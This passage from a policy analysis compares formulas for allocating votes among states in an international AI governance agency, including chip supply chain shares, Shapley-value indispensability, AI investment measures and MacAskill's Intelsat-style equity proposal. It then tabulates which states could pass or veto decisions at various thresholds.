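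- The materials row looks odd. It is supposed to show companies' home countries, yet Taiwan has 28% and Japan only 12%, despite Japan's lead in photoresists and blank wafers. The numbers look more like a record of where factories buy their materials. If Japanese companies really had half of this stage, Japan's vote share would rise from 12% to about 14%.
- The "EU" column probably includes the United Kingdom. Arm, the largest seller of licensed chip designs, is British, and the 3% left for "others" in that row is too small to hold it.
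- Official statistics would not necessarily be better. The industry category behind the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' figures also includes circuit boards and other electronic components, so states would get votes for those too.

### Votes by indispensability

An agency could instead ask how much AI hardware the world would lose without each state. Economists have a standard tool for this kind of question, the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. (It also serves as a measure of voting power.)

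Imagine that states join a chip-making project one at a time. Each state's contribution is the output that becomes possible when it joins:

contribution of a state = output with that state − output of the states that joined before it

A state's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group's output when it joins, over all the orders in which the states could join. Dividing this value by the full group's output gives the state's vote share.

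Suppose that five states each supply something without which no AI chip can be made. Any four of them together produce nothing, so the last one to join contributes the entire output. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders in which they can join, and each state comes last in 24 of them, so each gets 20% of the votes.

Now suppose D and E supply the same thing, so either can replace the other. D contributes only if A, B and C have all joined and E has not, so D must be fourth and E fifth. A, B and C can fill the first three places in six different orders. D is therefore decisive in 6 of the 120 orders and gets 5%, as does E. A, B and C split the other 90% equally, getting 30% each.

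D and E have lost three quarters of their votes, even though the world needs their product as much as before. They would have a strong reason to form a cartel, because if they traded and voted as a single state, they would be one of four indispensable members and get 25% of the votes instead of the 10% they hold separately. Indispensable states have reason to stay separate. In the first example, A and B have 40% between them, but would have only 25% if they merged.

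In the real supply chain, the obvious candidates for irreplaceable suppliers are the Netherlands (EUV machines), Japan (EUV photoresist), Taiwan (leading-edge fabrication and packaging), the United States (design software and much of the equipment) and South Korea (most HBM). If nobody could replace any of them, each would get 20% of the votes.

South Korea is the doubtful case because the American company Micron also makes HBM. If Micron could meet the whole world's demand, South Korea would get no votes at all, since no group could make chips without the United States and the United States would bring Micron with it. The other four would have 25% each. But Micron has only about 21% of the HBM market. Suppose that the world could make 21% of its AI chips without South Korea and needed it for the other 79%. The 21% is then split between four states and the 79% between five:

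- South Korea: 79% ÷ 5 = 15.8%
- each of the other four: 21% ÷ 4 + 79% ÷ 5 = about 21%

South Korea has 53% of the votes when the agency counts spending on accelerator components. Its share falls to 16% when votes depend on equipment, materials and chip design, while the Netherlands' share rises from zero to 21%.

These numbers are only an illustration. The calculation leaves out how soon a halt in exports would affect chip production. If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, factories could keep using the ones they have, although they would eventually need spare parts. If Japan stopped exporting photoresist, the effect would come much sooner, because factories use up photoresist with every wafer. The Shapley value treats the two countries as equals despite this difference. It also ignores stockpiles, which would weaken Japan's position more than the Netherlands'.

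It is also too strict about substitutes. China can't buy EUV machines but still makes small numbers of slower AI chips. If it could supply 4% of the world's AI computing power with no outside help, it would get 4% of the votes. That figure is probably too high, since Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and Chinese factories still rely on foreign equipment.

The biggest difficulty is deciding which states are indispensable. The trade-credit insurer Atradius finds AI hardware particularly dependent on three companies, Nvidia, ASML and TSMC. If only their home countries were listed, each country would get a third of the votes, and Japan and South Korea would get none. A longer list is just as easy to defend. Varadarajan and colleagues cite at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region had more than 65% of the world market. Each added state would reduce the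 others' shares. Expanding the list from five states to six, for example, would cut each share from 20% to 16.7%.

An agency would also have to know what every possible group of states could produce. Fourteen members can form 16,384 groups, counting the empty one, but only one group's output can ever be observed. Engineers would have to guess the rest under scrutiny from governments.

| Country or group | Equipment only | Value added, whole chain | Indispensability (illustration) |
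|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 38% | 21% |
| China | 4% | 11% | 0% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 11% | 21% |
| South Korea | 0% | 12% | 16% |
| Japan | 24% | 12% | 21% |
| Netherlands | 28% | 3% | 21% |
| Rest of the EU | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Malaysia | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Singapore | 0% | 1% | 0% |
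| India | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All others | 0% | 3% | 0% |

*Every country is a member. Equipment: the ten largest suppliers in the third quarter of 2025, by home country. Value added: 2022. Sourced: the equipment column and the first five rows for value added. Assumed: the other rows for value added, which divide the published totals for the EU and "others", and the list of indispensable states. Calculated: the indispensability column, from that list and Micron's share of HBM. Zero means less than 0.5%.*

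### Two other sources of data

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, maps a much longer supply chain, with 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity. It records which elements each of 47 countries and territories supplies. A country can hold a "position" in an element because a supplier has its headquarters there, because the work takes place there, or both. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies but only one through activity on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four through activity on its territory.

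At one vote per position, Switzerland would have nine votes if the agency counted companies and one if it counted places. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company link nor a place link proves that the government controls the activity.

A position also shows only that a country takes part, not how much it supplies, so ASML's monopoly would count for no more than a minor producer's share of the helium market. The United States and China would do well because they have several positions in most or all layers, while Japan has a few in each of many layers.

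An agency could correct for this by giving each element one vote and dividing that vote among the countries that supply the element, in proportion to their output. A country that is the only supplier of an element would still keep the whole vote, but with 137 elements that is only 0.7% of the total. The list also includes elements that are not really supplies, such as public subsidies and venues for setting standards, which a government could create to gain votes.

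Governments might also overlook positions they already hold. Liu and Turobov compared the map with 117 policy documents and found that a third of its elements appear in none of them.

Epoch AI studied the buyers in the supply chain, estimating in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its researcher Daniel Carey used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, to trace chips into the products that contain them and to model two events, a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains. The same method could estimate the loss when one supplier drops out, which is part of what a Shapley calculation needs. But such models usually assume that buyers can't easily switch suppliers, so they tend to overstate how hard each supplier is to replace.

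A formula could also base votes directly on exposure, but it is unclear whether more exposure should mean more votes or fewer. A state with more to lose from a crisis has a claim to a larger say in preventing one. In an agency with only two members, a formula based on that claim would give China 73% of the votes and the United States 27%. However, a state that could hold out longer has more bargaining power, and a formula that rewarded this would give the United States 73% and China 27%.

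## Votes by AI investment

If votes followed private investment in AI companies in 2025, the United States would have 83% of them and China less than 4%. That is the largest American share under any formula so far. Crediting the money to the investor's country instead of the company's would cut the American share to about 56% and help countries that mainly invest abroad, such as the UAE.

"AI investment" can mean the money investors put into AI companies, the money companies spend on data centres, or the money members pay to the agency itself. Adding the first two together would often count the same dollar twice. For example, an investor buys shares in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, and Oracle spends the payment on a data centre. OpenAI's five-year contract with Oracle, which starts in 2027, is worth $300 billion, so the double counting could be large.

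### Private investment in AI companies

The figures for American and Chinese investment come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a database from the company Quid. They cover private funding, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. In 2025 these companies raised $344.7 billion worldwide. American companies received $285.9 billion of it, or 82.9%, and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, or 3.6%.

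The United Kingdom comes third with 1.7% of the votes. France, Canada, India, Germany and Israel each have between 1% and 1.3%, Saudi Arabia has 0.6%, Singapore and South Korea have 0.5% each, and Japan has 0.3%. The UAE, Taiwan and the Netherlands are not among the fifteen countries ranked. Sweden ranks last with $0.97 billion in investment, so the three missing countries would each have less than 0.3% of the votes.

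These shares change quickly. Chinese companies raised about a third more in 2025 than in 2024, but China's share of the world total fell from 6.2% to 3.6% because American companies raised 160% more. China's vote share would be much larger if the agency used total investment since 2013. Among the fifteen countries with the highest totals for that period, China has 12% of the investment and the United States has 71%.

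Counting companies instead of dollars would also help places with smaller AI industries. Europe had 18% of the companies that received their first funding in 2025, compared with 6% of the money, while the United States had 56% of the companies. But founders could easily split one company into three. A formula that counted only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would instead favor the United States, giving it 96%.

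Another database gives noticeably different results. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses data from the research firm Preqin and finds $258.7 billion of venture capital in 2025, with 75% going to American companies, 6% to the EU, 5% to China and 5% to the United Kingdom. British companies received $13.8 billion, more than twice Stanford HAI's figure of $5.9 billion. Three large deals make up about half of the OECD's British total, so a different date or classification for those three could explain most of the gap. South Korea's share is also twice as large in the OECD data. The Asia Business Daily's *KCCI* (2025) cites an analysis of those data in which Korean companies received $1.57 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, or 1% of the total.

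The two databases differ most on generative AI, which attracted $170.9 billion in 2025 according to Stanford HAI and $35.3 billion according to the OECD. Different definitions must account for most of the gap. The OECD identifies AI companies partly by keywords in their descriptions. This would be a poor basis for votes, because a company could increase its government's share by adding AI keywords to its website.

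A few deals can also determine the vote shares. The five largest in the OECD data total nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the world's AI venture capital in 2025. An agency could reduce this effect by averaging investment over several years, but that would mean using older figures.

### Why China's share is too low

Private investment leaves out two of China's main sources of money, the state and the internal budgets of large companies.

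The Chinese government invests through guidance funds, which seek a financial return but also serve the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion that private investors have put into Chinese AI companies since 2013. Adding the guidance fund money would raise China's share of the fifteen-country total from 12% to 25% and lower the American share from 71% to 61%. Some of this money may already be in the private figures, because guidance funds often invest alongside private investors, so 25% is probably too high.

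Adding US government money would make little difference. Stanford HAI estimates that federal contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

Spending from company budgets is a larger gap in the data. When ByteDance builds a data centre with its own profits, the spending does not enter the private investment data because no investor buys shares. ByteDance's capital spending in 2025 was 150 billion yuan, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, much of it in cloud computing, according to the *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Together, the two companies spent about $39 billion, more than three times the private investment in all Chinese AI companies in 2025, although not all of their spending went to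 AI.

However, a formula that added internal spending for China alone would be hard to defend, because the American and European figures omit it too. Google and Microsoft also pay for data centres out of their own revenue. In Europe, the OECD mentions an experimental estimate that AI-related investment within the EU, including spending by companies and governments on their own systems, could have reached €294 billion in 2023. EU companies received only $15.8 billion of AI venture capital in 2025.

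The best available adjustment therefore adds only government money. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reports a Bank of America forecast that China would spend between $84 billion and $98 billion on AI capital projects in 2025, including $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies. Adding the $56 billion to both China's private investment and the world total gives:

China's adjusted share = (12.4 + 56) ÷ (344.7 + 56) = 17%

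The American share falls to 71%. This estimate is generous to China because the $56 billion was a forecast and covers capital projects rather than investment in companies, and because the estimate includes no comparable spending by other governments. China's true share of AI funding is probably between 4% and 17%.

State funding could grow further. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies, eleven times the year's private investment in Chinese AI companies.

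### Capital spending on data centres

Spending on data centres is a better measure than share sales of who is building AI capacity. It also includes the internal budgets that private investment data miss.

Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* estimates that American technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022 and Chinese companies about $67 billion. In an agency with only those two members, the United States would have 93% of the votes and China 7%.

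The Chinese figure is almost certainly too low. Researchers at Renmin University expected China's technology giants and telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). That is about $70 billion, after about $44 billion in 2024. These two years alone would give China about 12% against the American total since 2022. Aberdeen warns that Chinese spending is hard to track because it is spread across state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms.

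Planned spending, like planned data centres, is an unreliable basis for votes because plans change. In late 2025 ByteDance planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports a later plan of up to $70 billion. If planned spending counted, ByteDance's contribution to China's votes could have tripled with this change of plan.

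### The Gulf funds as investors

When Gulf sovereign funds invest their governments' money abroad, which country gains votes depends on whether the formula counts spending by site or by investor. MGX, an Emirati fund, announced a $43 billion AI campus in France in 2025. The campus would count for France under a site rule and for the UAE under an investor rule.

*Global FDI up 14% in 2025* (2026), by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, gives enough data to compare the two rules for cross-border projects, in which a company from one country builds a data centre in another. UNCTAD values such projects announced in 2025 at just over $270 billion.

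| Country | By site | By investor's home |
|---|---|---|
| France | 26% | not published |
| United States | 11% | 27% |
| South Korea | 8% | not published |
| United Arab Emirates | under 2% | 16% (MGX alone) |
| China | under 2% | 10% |
| Canada | under 2% | 9% |

*Calculated from UNCTAD's figures, with $270 billion as the total. The site figures cover only the first three quarters of 2025, so the true shares by site are somewhat higher. Countries with "under 2%" are not among UNCTAD's ten largest hosts.*

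MGX's project and another by the Canadian company Brookfield make up almost 90% of the French total. France would therefore lose nearly all of its 26% share if the agency credited investment to the investor's home country instead of the country where the site is located, and the UAE would go from almost nothing to third place or better.

An agency would not use this measure by itself, because it ignores domestic spending. When Amazon builds in Virginia, no money crosses a border, so the United States has only 11% by site despite being the world's largest builder of data centres. Aberdeen reports that American companies planned to spend $610 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Adding that amount to the total would reduce the MGX campus's share of the votes from 16% to about 5%. Even 5% is too high, since MGX will spend the money over several years.

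The choice of rule also affects which country gets credit for investments in American companies. MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a venture that plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. A site rule would credit all of Stargate to the United States, while an investor rule would credit MGX's part to the UAE and SoftBank's to Japan.

If votes for private AI investment went to the investor's country, every $10 billion that Gulf funds put into American AI companies in 2025 would move 2.9 percentage points of the vote from the United States to the Gulf. When votes go to the country whose companies receive the money, Saudi Arabia gets only 0.6% and the UAE less than 0.3%.

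The OECD data put a rough ceiling on this gain. Investors from the United States supplied 56% of AI venture capital in 2025, British investors 9%, Chinese investors 8% and EU investors 7%. That leaves 20% for everyone else, compared with about 8% when the company's home counts. The Gulf states share this 20% with Japan, Canada, Singapore and many others, so their own share must be well below it. (The OECD could not identify the investor's country for another $36 billion, and venture capital doesn't include every kind of investment that sovereign funds make.)

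Gulf governments would also gain some votes as hosts under a site rule. Amazon's cloud division and Humain, a Saudi AI company, announced a $5 billion infrastructure deal in May 2025. But the data centres already running in the UAE and Saudi Arabia account for only about 2% of the votes when compute counts by location, so both countries stand to gain more votes from investing than from hosting data centres.

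The case for each rule is much the same as for counting compute by location or by owner, except that an investor may control even less than an owner does. MGX leads the project in France, but a fund with a small stake in OpenAI can't tell the company which models to train.

Tracing the money is also difficult. About 2% of AI venture capital comes from investors in the Cayman Islands, which the OECD links to differences in taxation. An agency that used the data without adjustment would give the Cayman Islands more votes than South Korea or Saudi Arabia gets from its AI companies. The same problem affects foreign investment generally, which according to UNCTAD grew by 14% in 2025, but only by about 5% without the money that passed through financial centres such as Luxembourg and Ireland. London is a financial centre too, so some of the United Kingdom's 9% probably belongs to investors elsewhere.

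Allocating votes by investor country may also concentrate them. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) covers cross-border projects in strategic sectors, including AI infrastructure, chips and critical minerals, between 2020 and 2025. The three largest investor countries account for 69% of the projects' value, and the three largest recipients for 50%. In AI venture capital, recipients are more concentrated than investors, because so much foreign money goes to American companies.

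### Money paid to the agency

Votes could be based on what each member pays towards the agency's budget, instead of on measured investment in the AI industry. These payments are easy to audit because the agency receives them.

Votes would be too cheap. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimated that an AI agency that enforces standards would need between $50 million and $500 million a year. Even at $500 million, one percent of the votes would cost $5 million a year, and half of them $250 million. The money for MGX's French campus could fund the agency for more than 80 years.

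An agency that tied votes to payments would have to set each member's payment by formula to prevent members from freely buying votes. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. An AI agency could charge by compute or AI investment. Votes would then depend on the payment formula, so negotiators would still have to choose between compute, chip-making and investment.

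Voluntary payments would need separate treatment. They make up more than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget, according to Curl. If they earned votes, a rich member could pay more in the year of an important decision and less afterwards.

Members that fall behind on payments create another difficulty. The UN suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023, while the physics laboratory CERN let Greece stop paying its fees for a time during its debt crisis. If votes had strictly followed payments, Greece would have lost its votes during the crisis. An agency that got 83% of its money from the United States would struggle to punish it for not paying.

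Curl suggests that an AI organisation might separate payments from votes so that developing countries have more say. CERN already separates the two, giving each member one vote whatever it contributes.

### MacAskill's proposal

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal that ties votes to money paid in. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposed organisation would pay companies to develop AGI, and its members would agree to stop training the most advanced models on their own.

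Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that members of the original Intelsat invested capital and received returns on it. MacAskill keeps this arrangement but ties votes to each member's equity (the share of the organisation it owns) instead of its use.

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | yes |
| United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% together | yes |
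| Countries in good standing | 10% | unclear |
| Other buyers | 23% | countries only |

*All equity figures sourced (Forethought).*

A country is in good standing if it doesn't attack members or train advanced models without permission. Countries in good standing receive their 10% free, with half divided equally and half by population. The organisation sells the 23% in stages. Companies and individuals may buy some of it, but they get no votes.

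In the notes to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, Forethought's copy of the proposal, MacAskill says that giving the United States 52% of the vote underrepresents most of the world's people. He adds that it may be the best feasible option if the United States would refuse to join with less.

Equity in this organisation would cost far more than votes in an ordinary agency. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members and companies had to raise that amount through the 90% of equity they pay for, the American share would cost $578 billion. Under an equal split, each of the eight other founders would pay about $21 billion, roughly 8% of New Zealand's yearly GDP.

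Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. Whether the United States can also make those alone depends on which equity counts in the total.

| Equity that votes | Voting equity | American votes | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | no |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | no |
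| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | yes |
| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | yes |

*Sourced: the equity shares. Assumed: which equity votes. Calculated: the last three columns.*

If companies buy the whole 23% and only voting equity counts, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just above two thirds. Its share would be the same before anyone bought any of the 23%, unless the organisation counted unsold equity in the total.

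The American majority exceeds two thirds whenever the voting equity is 78 or less. If countries in good standing receive votes, other countries would only have to buy slightly more than one of the 23 points to prevent this. Without those votes, they would have to buy more than 11.

The organisation could also keep the total at 100 and count company-held equity as uncast votes. The United States would then need almost 15 more points for a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 in total, so with all of their votes it would reach 67%, enough to pass. If the eight had equal shares and one refused, the United States would also need votes from countries in good standing. The draft doesn't include a rule for counting these votes, so the same purchases by companies could leave the United States needing no allies or many.

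#### The missing founders' rule

MacAskill's summary includes a safeguard against American control. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members. Six of the nine founders must therefore agree, so the United States needs the support of five others, and any four founders can block a decision. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

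The draft treaty text in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States could then choose the company that develops AGI, set limits on the values the AI is trained to follow, decide when to release it and amend the treaty. It could also decide that other countries were no longer in good standing. If they lost their voting equity as a result, the American share would rise towards 77.6%.

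The summary includes two other checks that the treaty text omits. All founders would have access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres and, if the technology allows, the trained model would be encrypted so that unlocking it required two thirds of the founders. These checks would limit what the United States could do after winning a vote, but a state that could amend the treaty alone could also try to remove them.

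The omission is probably a drafting mistake, since the proposal says that major decisions should put "meaningful constraints on US power". MacAskill also describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Even so, the appendix as written describes a very different organisation from the one in the summary.

Several other points need an answer before anyone could calculate the votes exactly:

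- The text doesn't say how the eight founders divide their 15%. An equal split gives each 1.875%, while a split by GDP would give New Zealand very little.
- Countries in good standing receive equity, and votes follow equity, but the text lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Non-members may therefore own equity without votes.
- Only countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on the board of governors. The text doesn't say whether smaller shareholders can vote outside it, or whether free equity counts as investment.
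- Members may contribute goods and services instead of money. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests that Taiwan, which is not a founder, could get cheaper equity in return for chip factories. Someone would have to put a price on them.
- The EU and Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei") may buy equity, but only "countries" get votes. The EU is not a country, and two of its members are already founders.

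### The distributions compared

| Country or group | Private investment, by company's home | With Chinese state spending | Venture capital, by investor's home | MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.9% | 71.4% | 56% | 67.5% |
| China | 3.6% | 17.1% | 8% | 1.3% |
| Taiwan | 0.1% | 0.1% | in "all others" | 0.1% |
| South Korea | 0.5% | 0.4% | in "all others" | 2.4% |
| Japan | 0.3% | 0.3% | in "all others" | 2.4% |
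| Netherlands | 0.2% | 0.2% | in "rest of the EU" | 2.4% |
| Rest of the EU | 3.8% | 3.3% | 7% | 3.6% |
| United Kingdom | 1.7% | 1.5% | 9% | 2.4% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.2% | 0.2% | in "all others" | under 0.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.6% | 0.5% | in "all others" | 0.1% |
| Malaysia | 0.1% | 0.1% | in "all others" | 0.1% |
| Singapore | 0.5% | 0.5% | in "all others" | under 0.1% |
| India | 1.2% | 1.0% | in "all others" | 1.3% |
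| All others | 4.2% | 3.6% | 20% | 16.3% |

*Investment figures are for 2025, with every country as a member; columns may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. Sourced: the American, Chinese, British and EU shares of venture capital. Calculated: all other figures, from Stanford HAI's investment totals, the Bank of America forecast and MacAskill's equity shares. Assumed: for private investment, the split among Taiwan, the Netherlands, the UAE, Malaysia, the smaller EU members and "all others"; for MacAskill's proposal, that companies buy the whole 23%, only voting equity counts, the eight other founders have equal shares, and every non-founder is in good standing and votes its part of the 10%, using round population figures.*

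## Which states could pass or block decisions under each formula

If votes follow the location of AI chips, the United States can block any decision, and it can pass any decision alone if the required majority is no higher than 72%. If votes follow leading-edge fabrication, Taiwan is in that position and the United States can't block any decision. The other formulas fall between these two. The tests below use required majorities of 50%, two thirds, 75% and 85%.

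### Compute by location in full

The United States has 72% of the votes, China 10% and all other countries 18%.

The United States could pass decisions alone under either a 50% or a two-thirds threshold. Its opponents together hold 28% of the votes, and blocking a decision would take more than a third even under the two-thirds threshold.

At a 75% threshold, the United States needs 3 more points to pass a decision. China could supply them, as could the EU with its 4%, or Japan and India together with 1.5% each. Blocking a decision the United States supports takes more than 25 of the 28 points held by others, so China and almost every other country would have to oppose it. Without China, the others have only 18 points.

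The United States needs 13 more points to reach the 85% threshold. China's votes would bring the total to 82%, leaving 3 points to find among other states. If China refuses, the United States must win 13 of the other states' 18 points, so China can block a decision with the help of states that hold just over 5 points. The other states can block a decision without China only if states holding more than 15 of those 18 points oppose it. That would take nearly all of the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, the Gulf states and the rest, which agree on very little.

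According to Forethought, Intelsat's early agreements addressed a similar problem by requiring that important decisions have the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. After 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%, which the United States could get without any European support. Applied to compute by location, the initial rule would require 84.5% of the vote, so it would work almost exactly like an 85% requirement. After 60 days, China's 10 points would be enough to meet the lower requirement.

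### Every formula at four requirements

| Formula | Majority requirement | Sole control | Sole veto | Smallest blocking group without the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location | 50%, two thirds | US | US | none possible |
| Compute by location | 75% | none | US | China + more than 15 points |
| Compute by location | 85% | none | US | China + more than 5 points |
| Compute by owner | 50%, two thirds, 75% | US | US | none possible |
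| Compute by owner | 85% | none | US | China + more than 6.5 points |
| All wafers | 50% | none | none | China, Taiwan + more than 1 point |
| All wafers | two thirds | none | none | China + more than 1.3 points |
| All wafers | 75% | none | China | China |
| All wafers | 85% | none | China, Taiwan, South Korea | any one of these three |
| Leading-edge logic | all four | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |
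| Accelerator components | 50% | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea |
| Accelerator components | two thirds, 75%, 85% | none | South Korea, Taiwan | either one |
| Equipment | 50% | none | none | Netherlands, Japan |
| Equipment | two thirds | none | US | Netherlands, Japan |
| Equipment | 75% | none | US, Netherlands | Netherlands |
| Equipment | 85% | none | US, Netherlands, Japan | Netherlands or Japan |
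| Value added | 50% | none | none | South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan + more than 4 points |
| Value added | two thirds, 75% | none | US | any three of South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan |
| Value added | 85% | none | US | any two of the same four |
| Indispensability | 50% | none | none | any three of Taiwan, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea |
| Indispensability | two thirds, 75% | none | none | any two of the same four |
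| Indispensability | 85% | none | US and the same four | any one of the same four |
| Private investment | 50%, two thirds, 75% | US | US | none possible |
| Private investment | 85% | none | US | China + more than 11.4 points |
| Private investment with Chinese state spending | 50%, two thirds | US | US | none possible |
| Private investment with Chinese state spending | 75% | none | US | China + more than 7.9 points |
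| Private investment with Chinese state spending | 85% | none | US, China | China |
| Venture capital by investor | 50% | US | US | none possible |
| Venture capital by investor | two thirds | none | US | UK, China + more than 16.3 points |
| Venture capital by investor | 75% | none | US | UK, China + more than 8 points |
| Venture capital by investor | 85% | none | US | UK, China |
| MacAskill's proposal | 50%, two thirds | US | US | none possible |
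| MacAskill's proposal | 75% | none | US | all eight other founders + more than 5.5 points |
| MacAskill's proposal | 85% | none | US | seven of the eight other founders |

*Calculated: all entries, from the central figures in the share tables. Assumed: every country is a member, the figures labelled as assumed in those tables hold, and MacAskill's proposal has no separate founders' condition. Sourced: nothing directly. "Smallest" means the fewest states. "Points" are percentage points of the total vote, from any other states.*

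If decisions require 85% of the vote, the United States can veto them alone under nine of the twelve formulas, all but the three that count chip production. China has a sole veto only if the agency counts all wafers or adds Chinese state spending to private investment. The Netherlands and Japan have one under formulas that count equipment supply or how hard a country is to replace. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore and India never have one, and can affect a decision only by supplying the last few percentage points a coalition needs.

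Forethought's review notes that a higher voting requirement makes states less likely to be outvoted, but more of them have to agree before the body can act. Under the indispensability formula, each of the five supplying states can block a decision alone at 85%, so all five must agree. The review also finds that the strictest rules usually cover money, security and amendments. An AI agency could likewise require a simple majority to set its inspection schedule and 85% to change its voting formula.

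### Where the United States can't block

Counting production in American factories gives the United States 9% of the votes if all wafers count, 8% if only leading-edge logic counts and 1% if only accelerator components count. None of these shares is enough to block a decision alone, even at an 85% threshold. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the country makes roughly 10% of the world's chips, also too little for a veto, and uses about a quarter. Votes based on chips used would give the United States a veto at 85% and make it a borderline case at 75%, where blocking takes more than 25%.

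If all wafers are counted, the United States could still block decisions at the 85% threshold with one large ally, such as Japan, whose 13.5% would bring their combined share to 22.5%. Under the other two production formulas, the United States could not form a blocking minority without Taiwan or South Korea. In leading-edge logic, all the states except Taiwan have exactly 15% combined, one vote short of a blocking minority. In accelerator components, the United States and Japan have 8% combined, while South Korea and Taiwan have 92%. South Korea and Taiwan could pass anything together, and either could block the other at thresholds of two thirds or higher.

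TSMC's new factories in Arizona could raise the American share of leading-edge logic to between 19% and 26% by 2028. A share in that range would give the United States a sole veto at an 85% threshold, and at the top of the range also at 75%, but only if the agency counted factories by location.

### How a data error changes a veto

An error in a state's vote share usually changes its influence roughly in proportion. But when the state is close to the share needed to block a decision, a fraction of a percentage point can give it a veto or take one away.

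Under the older estimate of compute by location, who can pass or block a decision may depend on whether it requires "at least" or "more than" a given share of the vote. Epoch AI's cluster count of May 2025 gives the United States about 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%. If a decision needs at least 85%, the United States and the others can pass it over China's objection, because together they have exactly 85%. If it needs more than 85%, China can block it alone. Similarly, the United States can pass a decision alone if it needs at least 75%, but not if it needs more than 75%.

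The published 15% is also rounded, so China's true share could be 14.6%, which would give it no veto under either wording, or 15.4%, which would give it one under both. The wording matters only when every other member sides with the United States, because on these figures China needs just one small partner to block a decision.

Smuggled chips raise the same problem for the current estimate. The table shows results for each way of counting compute, using both Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents and the top of its 90% range, 1.6 million.

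| How the agency counts compute | China, median smuggling | China, high smuggling | Smuggled chips needed for a sole veto at 85% | Rough chance of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | 8.5% | 12.7% | 2.1 million | 2% |
| By location | 10% | 14.7% | 1.65 million | 4% |
| By use | 11.1% | 16.7% | 1.3 million | 10% |

*Smuggled chips in H100-equivalents. Sourced: the median and high smuggling estimates, and 10% by location. Calculated: all other figures. Assumed: the 10% by location includes a median amount of smuggled chips, Chinese companies rent 24% of their compute abroad, and the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (skewed towards high values) fitted to Epoch AI's median and upper bound.*

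In the high case by location, China's share is 14.7%, which rounds to 15% but is below the threshold for a sole veto under either wording. The chances in the last column cover only the uncertainty about smuggling. They don't account for whether the 10% in the AI Chip Imports explorer already includes smuggled chips, which is unclear. If it includes none, the high case could raise China's share to as much as 17%, enough for a sole veto.

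If the extra Chinese chips come out of other countries' totals and the American share stays at 72%, the other countries' share drops from 18% to about 13%. They could then no longer block a decision requiring 85% of the vote without China, and China would need only a fraction of a percentage point from any of them to block it.

Several other results depend on errors that are well within the ranges given for each formula.

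| Formula and requirement | State | Central share | Line | Range | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location, 75% | United States | 72% | 75% | 68–78% | sole control |
| All wafers, two thirds | China | 32% | over 33.3% | 29–34% | sole veto |
| Leading-edge logic, 85% | Taiwan | 85% | 85% | 75–95% | sole control |
| Accelerator components, 50% | South Korea | 53% | 50% | 47–64% | sole control |

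*Calculated: the lines, all the ranges except the first, and the central shares for all wafers and accelerator components. Sourced: the American 72%. Assumed: Taiwan's 85% and the lower end of the American range.*

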